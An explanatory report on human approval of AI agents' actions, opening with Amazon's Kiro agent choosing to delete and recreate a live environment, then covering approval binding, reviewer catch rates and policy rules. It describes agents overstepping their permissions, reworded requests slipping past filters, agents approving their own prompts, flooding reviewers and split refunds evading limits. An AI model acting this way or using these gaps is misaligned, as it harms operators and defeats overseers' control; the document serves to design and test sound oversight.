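A dispute about Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, centred on an over-broad role. In December 2025 an interruption hit Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use to track their spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the *Financial Times* report that made the case public. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes, that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. An AWS spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the event had interrupted a single cost-management service.

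Amazon publicly blamed user error, saying that a misconfigured role was the cause and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual changes. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". According to the *Financial Times*, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and gave them the same permissions. These accounts are compatible, because an agent that inherits an engineer's role also inherits any excess permissions in it.

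The newspaper also reported that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require for such changes. In its reply, Amazon didn't say whether an approval was missing, but it listed mandatory peer review for access to live systems among the safeguards it added afterwards. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers access by agents. Amazon also disputed the newspaper's account of a second incident, calling the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

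Amazon says that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default, and that developers configure which actions it can take. The person running the agent answers that request, whereas peer review involves somebody else. If the *Financial Times* is right that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, the intersection rule wouldn't have helped either, because intersecting two identical sets of permissions removes nothing. A role for Kiro that excluded deleting live systems would have blocked the deletion, even with the engineer's own role misconfigured.

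## Confirmation inside the workflow

Where a role check would simply refuse a clerk's $900 refund, in-workflow confirmation holds it for somebody with more authority to decide.

### Eight steps from call to record

Suppose a clerk at the invented retailer asks the agent to refund $900 for a coffee machine that arrived broken. The refund goes through eight steps, and each can go wrong.

1. Software outside the model intercepts the call before it reaches the payment system. This fails if the agent can make the same payment by another route, such as the payment provider's website.
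2. The software pauses the run and saves its state, including the conversation and the pending call. If the only copy is in the program's memory, a restart loses the request.
3. The software looks up who may approve a refund of this size. A system that asks whoever started the run will ask the clerk, who lacks the authority.
4. The support manager receives the request. If it contains only a one-line summary, she can't tell a justified refund from a mistaken one.
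5. The software authenticates the answer, which means checking who gave it. Otherwise the "yes" could come from a colleague at the manager's unlocked computer, or from the agent.
6. The software checks the conditions again. While the request waited, another clerk may have refunded the order by hand.
7. The refund runs once. A retry after a timeout could pay the customer twice.
8. The software records who approved the refund, what the request showed her and what happened next. If the agent can edit this record, it proves little.

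### Intercepting a call in CUGA

CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM, acts by writing code. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham et al., 2026) describes CUGA's Tool Approval mechanism, which scans that code for calls to sensitive tools before any of it runs. If the scan finds one, CUGA pauses until a person confirms, unless the company has configured automatic approval.

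Checking the code catches requests that a check on the user's wording would miss. In the demonstration, a separate filter blocks a request to delete every contact in a customer database. In a hypothetical follow-up, a reworded request gets past the filter and leads the agent to write code that deletes a database. Tool Approval still pauses the run because it checks for the tool call, not for particular words in the request. However, a scan can miss how much the code will do. It may find one refund call inside a loop without showing whether the loop will run once or 300 times.

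If several Tool Approval policies match, CUGA applies only the one with the highest priority, which can cause trouble if the policies require different things. Suppose the retailer requires a person to confirm large refunds, but a higher-priority policy automatically approves refunds to regular customers. A $900 refund to a regular customer matches both, so it would run without a person's confirmation. To prevent this, the retailer would have to give the stricter policy the higher priority or write a third policy for the overlap. It would face a similar problem if one policy required the support manager's approval and another required finance's, because CUGA would ask for only one of the two approvals.

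CUGA's design requires a human's confirmation but doesn't specify whose. A company using it must add its own way to find the right approver and check who answered. There is also no measurement of how well Tool Approval works. Shlomov and colleagues found that, with one model, adding five policies raised CUGA's completion rate on business tasks from 46.2 to 78.2 per cent, but none of the five was a Tool Approval policy.

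### Pausing and resuming

CUGA runs on LangGraph, a framework for building agents. According to its developer, LangChain, a paused run waits indefinitely for an answer, so the company has to decide separately what happens if none comes. When the answer arrives, LangGraph restarts the current step from its beginning. If that step emails the customer that her refund is under review and then pauses for the manager, she will get the same email again when the manager answers. LangChain recommends placing such actions after the pause or making them safe to repeat.

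LangGraph can also apply an answer to the wrong question. If one step pauses several times, LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order. For example, a step might ask a manager about a $200 refund and then about the $900 one. She approves the first, but before the step restarts, another clerk pays the $200, so the code skips that question. LangGraph then uses her "yes" to answer the $900 question, which she has never seen. LangChain therefore tells developers not to skip or reorder questions within a step.

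LangChain advises reading prices, stock and policies again after a long pause, before changing anything. People's circumstances can change too. In the access-request design that Vuppala describes for Biometric Update, the workflow stops for review if the employee who asked to see a client's data no longer works with that client.

### What an approval is for

An approval should describe the action precisely enough for software to recognise it and reject any other. Binding an approval means making it valid only for the action described.

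| The software binds the approval to | At the retailer, this prevents |
|---|---|
| The tool | Using approval of a refund to issue store credit |
| The arguments | Paying $925 when the manager agreed to $900 |
| The target | Paying a different card, or refunding a different order |
| The approver | Accepting an answer from somebody without authority over large refunds |
| An expiry time | Using Monday's approval on Friday, after the customer has accepted a replacement |
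| A single use | Paying $900 twice |

*Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agents' authorisation rules, includes a strict form of in-workflow confirmation. When a reviewer approves a call, trusted software issues a permit that contains the operation and its exact arguments. A protected call needs a matching, unused permit from the same task. The call must also pass the ordinary authorisation rules, so an approval can't override them.

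Suppose the manager approves a refund of $900 to the card that paid for the coffee machine. Before the refund runs, the customer writes that she has a new card and would like her $25 delivery fee back as well. The agent changes the call to $925 and the new card. If the software recorded only that the manager had approved "the refund", the larger payment would go to a card the manager had never seen. With a permit like *Agenra*'s, the call matches the approved tool but not the approved amount or card, so the software rejects it before it reaches the payment system, and the agent must ask the manager again.

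If the approver agrees to the new version, the old approval could still be valid, and the agent might make both payments. The software should cancel the old approval when it issues the new one. A limit of one refund per order would also stop the second payment. *Agenra* keeps such limits separate from permits, and a call has to satisfy both.

Another approach is to save a snapshot of the call's parameters before contacting an approver, as the system in *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) does. If the software then executes the snapshot, nothing the agent does in the meantime can change the payment. This is safe, but the customer who asked for the new card would still get the $900 on the old one.

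Single-use permits are harder to apply when a call fails. In *Agenra*, a call uses up its permit even if the tool fails, so the manager would get the same question twice after a payment outage. Vuppala's design avoids this for access requests. If the request system saves a request but its reply times out, an identical retry from the same caller returns the original tracking number and creates no second request.

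### The chat window and the separate channel

Confirmation is quickest in the window where the user is already talking to the agent, because she knows what she asked for. This suits a developer confirming a change to her own files, but not a clerk who needs someone else's authority for a $900 refund. If the agent operates the user's browser, it may be able to press the confirm button itself. Vuppala argues that a recorded confirmation then means nothing. For riskier actions, he would require something the agent can't produce, such as a biometric check or a tap to use a passkey (a sign-in credential held on a person's device).

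A separate channel, such as an app on the manager's phone, can reach someone outside the conversation and keep her answer out of the agent's control. But she hasn't followed the conversation, so the request must supply the context. The software that runs the agent must also get the decision directly from the approval system. LangChain advises treating the message that resumes a run only as a sign that someone has come back, then looking up the decision and pausing again if it is still pending.

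### Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a published standard for asking a person for consent through a separate device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) gives examples unrelated to AI, such as a bank teller verifying a customer or a shopper using a phone to authorise a payment at a till. The person who consents doesn't need to control the device where the request started, so the standard also suits a manager approving an agent's action. At the retailer, it would work as follows.

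1. The program that runs the agent sends a request directly to the company's sign-in service. The request identifies the manager, lists the access it needs and can include a short message.
2. The service returns an identifier and a time limit, which is 120 seconds in the standard's example.
3. The service contacts the manager's phone, verifies her identity and asks for her decision.
4. If she agrees, the program receives an access token, which is a temporary credential for the payment system. Depending on the setup, the program checks repeatedly for the token, collects it after a notification or receives it directly.

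The identifier yields tokens only once, but a token can still allow more than the manager approved, like the mail credential in Zhou and Zhang's example. Vuppala recommends a companion standard, Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a request specify one action on one resource. The payment system would still have to enforce that limit.

Two of CIBA's safeguards work better for a shopper at a till than for a distant manager. The short message can be a code that appears on both devices, so the shopper knows the request on her phone is for the purchase in front of her. The manager can't see the clerk's screen, so she needs the details of the refund instead. To prevent unwanted requests, the standard also has an optional secret code that the user must supply before a request can reach her phone. The program is not allowed to store this code, so an agent would have to contact the manager for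 it before asking for her approval.

### The IBM, Auth0 and Yubico design

In 2026 IBM, the identity company Auth0 and the security-key maker Yubico promoted a design that combines CIBA with a physical key. IBM says its watsonx agents propose actions and a "consent engine" checks each one against the company's policies. Routine actions proceed, but for risky ones Auth0 sends the approver a CIBA request with details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For the most serious, the approver must also tap a YubiKey. Kaul, an IBM consultant who co-wrote Yubico's account, suggests requiring a person's authorisation for transfers above a threshold, payments to new counterparties, access to highly sensitive documents and releases of code to critical systems.

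The companies claim that the tap proves the approver is physically present, ties the approval to a verified identity, can't be replayed and stops the approver from credibly denying the approval later (non-repudiation). These are vendors' accounts of their own products, and neither reports a test of the combined design. TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, an opinion piece by a Yubico product manager, argues that criminals can intercept approvals sent by phone notification.

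A tap on the key ties the manager directly to the refund if the key signs that particular request. If she uses the key only to sign in, the signature shows just that she signed in, and other software has to connect her to the refund. Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 Ships Hardware-Backed Authorization for AI Agent Workflows* reports that Yubico's newer firmware supports signing individual actions, using a developer preview of an emerging web standard. The system that executes the action must also refuse to proceed without a valid signature, and Yubico describes hardware proof without such a check as "a signature with no enforcement point".

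A valid signature shows who approved a request, but not whether the decision was good. If the manager taps her key for every request without reading any, the retailer will still have proof that she approved each one.

### Single actions, plans and batches

Most deployed agents ask about one command or call at a time, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which surveys 15 systems that ask for approval while they run. Some use a wider boundary. Codex, for example, lets operations run inside an isolated environment and asks only when one would reach outside it. Approving single actions makes it easy to bind each approval to the exact action, because every argument is known. It also produces the most requests, and the approver may not see the combined effect of the steps.

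A plan shows the approver where the agent's actions lead, but some of its details don't exist yet. If the plan is to look up an order, refund its price and write to the customer, nobody knows the price until the agent has looked it up. The software can instead limit the approval to, for example, this order, the original card and no more than $900. The agent must then ask again before exceeding these limits.

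*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested checks at intermediate points in a task. The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents and found that people usually confirmed a result, traced any error to its source, corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps. They used this pattern to build a model that places checks to minimise the total expected time. In a study with 48 participants, 81 per cent preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54 per cent less time. The study measured efficiency in tasks where people could repair mistakes. A check on a payment has to come before the agent sends it, even if a later check would save time.

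Batches suit similar actions that can wait. The retailer's four daily deletions could go to one person as a single list every afternoon. The approval should cover exactly those four accounts, so that the agent can't add a fifth, and the approver should be able to reject one without rejecting the rest. A mistake in a batch does more damage than a mistake in a single action. Pan and Hou's system raises an action's risk by one level if it covers more than five items and by another level if it affects more than ten entities, so a batch may need approval even when each action in it would not.

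### What the approver needs to see

The facts that make an action harmful may not appear in the action itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so an approver who sees only the final call has no reason to object.

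Hossain and colleagues propose that an approval request quote the user's original restriction, give the exact action, and state in one place what the action would do in light of the earlier steps. Each claim should link to a record the approver can open, and the request should show any gaps in the evidence. In their example, the request would state that the attachment contains data from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The approver would then judge whether sending it breaks the restriction.

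One study tested four versions of the request on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful actions.

| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
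| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of reorganising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful actions with the reorganised version than with the log, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with each version. The volunteers also saw far more harmful requests than the retailer's manager would, so these results don't show how often reviewers catch rare ones.

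The study assumed that the consequence statements were correct. In a separate test, the software that would have to produce them detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could make approvers too trusting, so they want every claim to be easy to check. A request can also misrepresent the action that will run, so its details should come from the pending call, not from the agent's description of it.

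For the coffee machine, the manager would need to see:

- the clerk's request and the refund policy that applies
- the order, the exact amount and the card that will receive it
- the photograph of the damage and any earlier refunds on the same order
- the result, which is that the customer gets $900 back and keeps the machine
- anything the agent couldn't verify, such as whether the courier has accepted blame
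- when the request expires

Pan and Hou's design can supply part of this through a preview, in which a tool reports what it would change before changing it.

The manager also needs useful ways to answer. Some systems in the *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* survey offer only "allow" and "deny", while others let the approver edit the action or attach comments. Editing saves time, but a manager who raises the refund from $900 to $950 has both requested and approved the extra $50. When an outside system handles approvals, LangChain advises treating a changed request as a new one. At the retailer, that would let the software send the $950 refund to a second person.

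## How often human reviewers catch a harmful action

In-workflow confirmation prevents harm only if the approver notices that something is wrong. The retailer's support manager can have the order, photograph and refund policy in front of her and still approve a refund she should have refused. In experiments so far, people have caught between about one in seven and about three in four harmful actions.

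### One dangerous command in each session

The largest experiment produced the lowest figure. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported it in an August announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment, where the agent asked permission before running commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

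Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. Anthropic ran the same commands through the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check that reviews calls in place of the user, and it blocked 937 (89 per cent). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
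| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, so these testers would have added very little to the classifier.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5 per cent of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the fastest clickers, in which case habit would explain only part of the drop.

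Anthropic also gives no figure for how many safe commands the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent, so the 89 per cent score is little guide to how much legitimate work the classifier would interrupt.

### What approval rates leave out

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many of them click by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate can't settle the matter, because it depends on three things at once. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of harmful requests the reviewer rejects and f the share of safe requests she rejects, then:

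approval rate = (1 − h)(1 − f) + h(1 − d)

Suppose the retailer's manager receives 100 requests for large refunds in a month and two of them are wrong (again, illustrative figures). If she rejects only those two, her approval rate is 98 per cent. If she approves both and rejects three good requests, it is 97 per cent, which looks slightly stricter even though she caught neither wrong request. The approval rate is therefore of little use until somebody finds out which refunds were wrong.

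The 97 per cent also leaves out prompts that users have switched off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Of the 16 agent users recruited for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and 3 said they read prompts carefully. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. Software that stops asking after a run of approvals could therefore give an agent standing permission because the user was tired of prompts.

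Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than prompts. But a developer may reject a harmless plan because she prefers another approach, wants a smaller change, or realises on reading it that her own instructions were unclear. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were harmful, or how many harmful plans users approved.

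An experiment with 48 people gives some support to reviewing plans, for a different reason. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people's ability to stop such actions once they were visible didn't improve as much. Agreeing on a plan may therefore prevent some problematic actions without making people better at catching the rest. At the retailer, a plan to "refund the customer's order" could be sensible, and the agent could still put the wrong card in the call.

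### How the testers differ from a named approver

Anthropic published the 13.6 per cent figure in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The test cases also favoured the classifier. They were clearly dangerous commands, on which it should do best because Anthropic built it to block irreversible and destructive actions.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to protect, and anyone who guessed that the environment was disposable had no strong reason to refuse a deletion. A participant in another laboratory study of coding agents said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more on serious work. The testers may have been more careful because they knew someone was watching, but they didn't know that their approvals were being measured.

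A finance or database owner who sees three requests a day answers for the money or the records, knows what normal activity looks like, and would take about 17 working days to reach her fiftieth request. Nobody in Anthropic's experiment worked under those conditions, so neither the 13.6 per cent nor the 17 per cent early in a session estimates how well she would do. She may do much better, but the harmful requests she gets are likely to be less obvious than a dangerous command. An invoice with one changed digit in the bank account number looks like any other, and months may pass between such invoices.

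Anthropic has some evidence from real work, where users had something to lose. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

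### Experiments by other researchers

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry, who are therefore more like the retailer's staff. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones.

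These people refused far more often than Anthropic's testers did. They read plain descriptions of each action instead of shell commands, answered only 18 prompts, and faced a day in which more than a third of the actions were unrequested. Their refusals also varied widely by action. A public post saying that the user was travelling was approved by 20.6 per cent, while 88.2 per cent approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Most users would probably not mind that call, so an unrequested action isn't necessarily harmful.

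Checking an agent's finished work can be harder than judging a proposed action. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

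In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant made at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but only 35 cases produced evidence that could expose the defect, and the participant misread it in 5 of those. For example, one billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example in the instructions wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. People who solved a task took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for those who missed the defect. Self-rated beginners fixed 16.7 per cent of the defects and self-rated advanced programmers fixed 57.1 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

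The table sets these results beside those of Hossain and colleagues, whose volunteers judged approval requests in four formats.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Harmful or faulty cases | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | Two tasks in six with a hidden defect | 39% |
| Yan | 34 people from outside software | Seven actions in 18 | 59.6% |
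| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | Six decisions in 12 | 45.0% to 75.8%, depending on the format |

The experiments differ too much to rank the reviewers. In all of them except Anthropic's, at least a third of the cases people judged were bad, which gave reviewers good reason to keep looking. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies in this field use artificial checking tasks, and research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning.

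A clearer record of an agent's steps doesn't always help reviewers catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that an agent shows of its steps and tested it on 12 people. The participants found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier study from the same project, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The retailer's manager could make the same mistake if the agent gave a neat account of how it arrived at $900.

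### Habituation and automation bias

Habituation and automation bias may explain much of this. Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations instead of looking for independent evidence. As Dissanayake and colleagues recount, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need when the automation fails. Later researchers found that people monitor reliable automation less. Studies of security warnings and privacy notices also found that each additional notice uses up attention. This research makes a decline in care plausible, but it doesn't provide a rate for people approving an agent's actions.

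In the programming experiment, participants may have become less careful after the agent completed just one task correctly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Fewer prompts alone may not restore attention. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for when the agent should ask, and received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. They approved 66.8 per cent of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40.3 per cent among people who saw every action. The comparison is exploratory and covers only actions that people had chosen to be asked about, so it doesn't prove that the rules made them careless. People who have already set a rule may feel that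 part of the checking is done. All the groups reported a high sense of control, so self-reports are a poor test of an approval system.

Poor confirmation prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command without its effect. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people supervised an agent on web pages designed to manipulate visitors. Supervision helped the agent avoid more of the tricks, but it narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load.

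### How many reviewers a company needs

A company can estimate its reviewing load with one line of arithmetic:

reviewers needed = requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

The table applies it to the invented retailer, assuming an eight-hour day.

| Calls sent to a person each day | Requests per hour | Reviewers at 30 seconds each | At 2 minutes | At 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,559 | 320 | 2.7 | 10.7 | 26.7 |
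| 554 messages, refunds and deletions | 69 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 14 large refunds, deletions, production changes and grants of access | 1.75 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

These are minimums because they assume that requests arrive evenly and that reviewers do nothing else. A manager who can give only half her time to approvals counts as half a reviewer.

The number of reviewers a company needs depends heavily on how long each request takes to review, and a company that measures how long its reviewers take now may get a dangerously low estimate. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision. At that pace, one person could answer all 2,559 of the retailer's requests in 5.6 hours. The company should instead time someone reviewing a request properly.

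Hiring more reviewers allows more time for each request but doesn't remove the repetition. If three reviewers shared the 554 calls, each would reach 50 requests in a little over two hours, and by 50 requests Anthropic's testers were catching only about 5 per cent of harmful actions. At five minutes each, the 14 sensitive calls would take 70 minutes a day, divided among several approvers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes human attention as a limited resource that each request depletes, and models an attacker who floods the reviewer with requests. Its results come from modelling, not from observing people, but limiting how many requests the agent can send to one approver in an hour would be a simple precaution.

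A more accurate agent doesn't necessarily need less review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed humans to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. A company therefore has to measure how much review its own system needs.

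Human review can also cost more than running the model. In the article *Where AI agents pay off*, McKinsey estimates that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75 per cent of the variable cost of running a customer-service agent in banking, and model use for 20 to 25 per cent. McKinsey attributes much of the oversight to specialists in risk and the business function, and expects them to review 10 to 20 per cent of runs when a bank takes on new customers. It doesn't explain how it made these estimates, and says model costs matter more in tasks such as writing code.

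### Testing approvers with planted requests

An organisation can measure how often its own approvers catch a harmful action by planting requests it knows to be wrong. The retailer could adapt the basic design of Anthropic's experiment as follows.

1. Collect errors that have happened or nearly happened, such as a refund to a card that didn't pay for the order.
2. Turn them into requests with the usual format and evidence, and put them in the approver's normal queue at irregular times. Add some requests that look odd but are correct, to find out whether she rejects good ones too.
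3. Have the software discard every planted action, whatever the answer, and label it as a test in the permanent record.
4. Record the decision, the time it took and the evidence she opened.
5. Tell her the result and discuss any miss.

Approvers should know that the company runs such tests, but not when. A manager who discovers a secret test may reasonably conclude that the company is trying to catch her out.

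Two planted requests a month give only 24 a year, among roughly 1,200 real requests for large refunds. If the manager catches 18, her rate is 75 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 53 to 90 per cent. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because someone who misses 12 per cent of bad requests would still catch all 24 about one time in 20. Planting many more would narrow the interval, but frequent bad requests keep people more alert than real work does.

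Scores also depend on which errors the company plants. In the programming experiment, the share of people who fixed a hidden defect ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. A retailer that plants only obviously wrong refunds will overestimate how well its approvers catch errors. Comparisons are fairer when two approvers face errors of similar difficulty, or when the same kinds of error appear before and after a change to the request screen.

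With those precautions, the tests can show that an approver misses a particular kind of error under her normal workload, or that a new screen helps. The number of harmful actions getting through also depends on how often the agent proposes them, so the tests can't measure it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends similar tests for AI developers, using systems instructed to sabotage research, and cautions that a controlled experiment doesn't quite measure the oversight achieved in real work.

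When a reviewer misses a harmful action, the company learns most by finding out why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for signals, in which the evidence has to be available and the person has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Suppose the manager approves a planted refund to the wrong card. If the request never showed which card paid for the order, the retailer should change the request to show it. If it showed the card and she didn't look, she may have too many requests or too little time. If she saw the mismatch but thought customers could choose any card, she needs to learn the refund policy.

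## Conditional rules

A conditional rule lets software decide routine calls based on their facts, so a person sees only those that need judgement. At the invented retailer, software can compare every refund's destination with the card that paid for the order. It checks the 150th refund of the day in the same way as the first, but it checks only what the rule's author thought to test.

### The decision function

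Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes such a decision as a function with three inputs and two outputs:

authorize(call, passport, policy) → (decision, log entry)

The passport is a signed record of the agent's identity, the kinds of action open to it and its limits, such as $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a day. The policy is a list of conditions for one kind of action, such as refunds. The decision is allow, deny or escalate. Uchibeke's system, the Open Agent Passport, runs this function before each tool call and aims for five properties:

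- Determinism: the same inputs always produce the same decision, and no language model takes part in it.
- Completeness: every valid set of inputs produces a decision.
- Failing closed: the decision is deny if the passport is invalid, expired or suspended, or if the policy is unavailable.
- Non-bypassability: the call can't run unless the decision is allow.
- Auditability: every decision produces a signed log entry.

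The function is non-bypassable only if the program that runs the agent uses it for every call. Kodathala's gateway had the same weakness when agents' built-in tools bypassed it. An escalated call also can't run until a person consents and a new decision then allows it.

The published algorithm checks the passport first, then the policy's conditions, and denies the call if any of them is true. If none is true, it escalates the call when the passport is marked as requiring approval. Because the mark applies to the passport and not to individual calls, the algorithm can't send only the large refunds to a person. Uchibeke's reference software doesn't yet implement escalation, so companies have to add it themselves.

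Uchibeke tested the system in a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which people tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorised transfers. By March 2026 the contest had produced 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6 per cent) succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 did, but that policy permitted no actions and set a limit of $0, so no transfer could have passed. The contest shows that a persuaded model couldn't override the policy, but not how well a policy that permits ordinary payments would separate customers from attackers. Participants also chose which level to attempt, and Uchibeke founded the company that runs the system.

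Speed is unlikely to be a problem. The median decision took 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, not counting the time for the request to travel there and back.

### A refund rule

Suppose the retailer's support manager no longer wants routine refunds to wait for a person. She replaces the agent's $100 limit with a rule, which the software reads from the top and stops at the first line that applies:

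1. If the money would not return to the original payment method, deny.
2. If the amount is above $500, escalate to the support manager.
3. Otherwise, allow.

| Call | Original payment method? | Above $500? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 for the cracked kettle, to the card that paid | Yes | No | Allow |
| $900 for the coffee machine, to the card that paid | Yes | Yes | Escalate |
| $900 for the coffee machine, to a new card | No | Not tested | Deny |

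Denial suits calls that the agent should never make, whoever asks, while escalation suits calls that are sometimes right. This rule will deny a refund to a customer whose card account has closed, so the retailer needs another way to pay her, such as a bank transfer that finance makes without the agent. If many customers are in that position, the retailer should escalate these refunds instead.

The software must look up the original payment method in the payment records. If it relies on what the agent reports, a customer who deceives the agent also gets past the rule. Uchibeke's example refund policy has this weakness. It denies refunds whose reason code isn't on an approved list, but the agent supplies the code as an argument of the call, so an agent that believes a false story can enter an approved code.

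Even with reliable data, the rule limits the size and destination of a refund but doesn't check whether the customer deserves it, so it will allow a $480 refund for a coffee grinder that works perfectly.

### Two refunds of $480

If the same customer asks for $480 on Monday and another $480 on Tuesday, the rule allows both, and $960 leaves the company without anyone reviewing it. Splitting a payment to stay under a limit is called structuring. Uchibeke acknowledges that the Open Agent Passport has this gap because it evaluates each call separately, and says a draft of the next version keeps running totals.

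The retailer can repair its rule by replacing the test on the amount with a test on the total:

refunds to this customer in the past 30 days + this refund > $500

Monday's $480 refund brings the total to $480, so the software allows it. A second $480 refund on Tuesday would bring the total to $960, so it goes to the manager.

The repair works only if the total is accurate. If both requests arrive at the same moment, the software might read a total of $0 for each and allow both. The software has to check the total and add the new refund in one step, then subtract the refund if the payment fails. A customer with two accounts also has two totals, though also keeping a total for each payment card would catch some of these cases.

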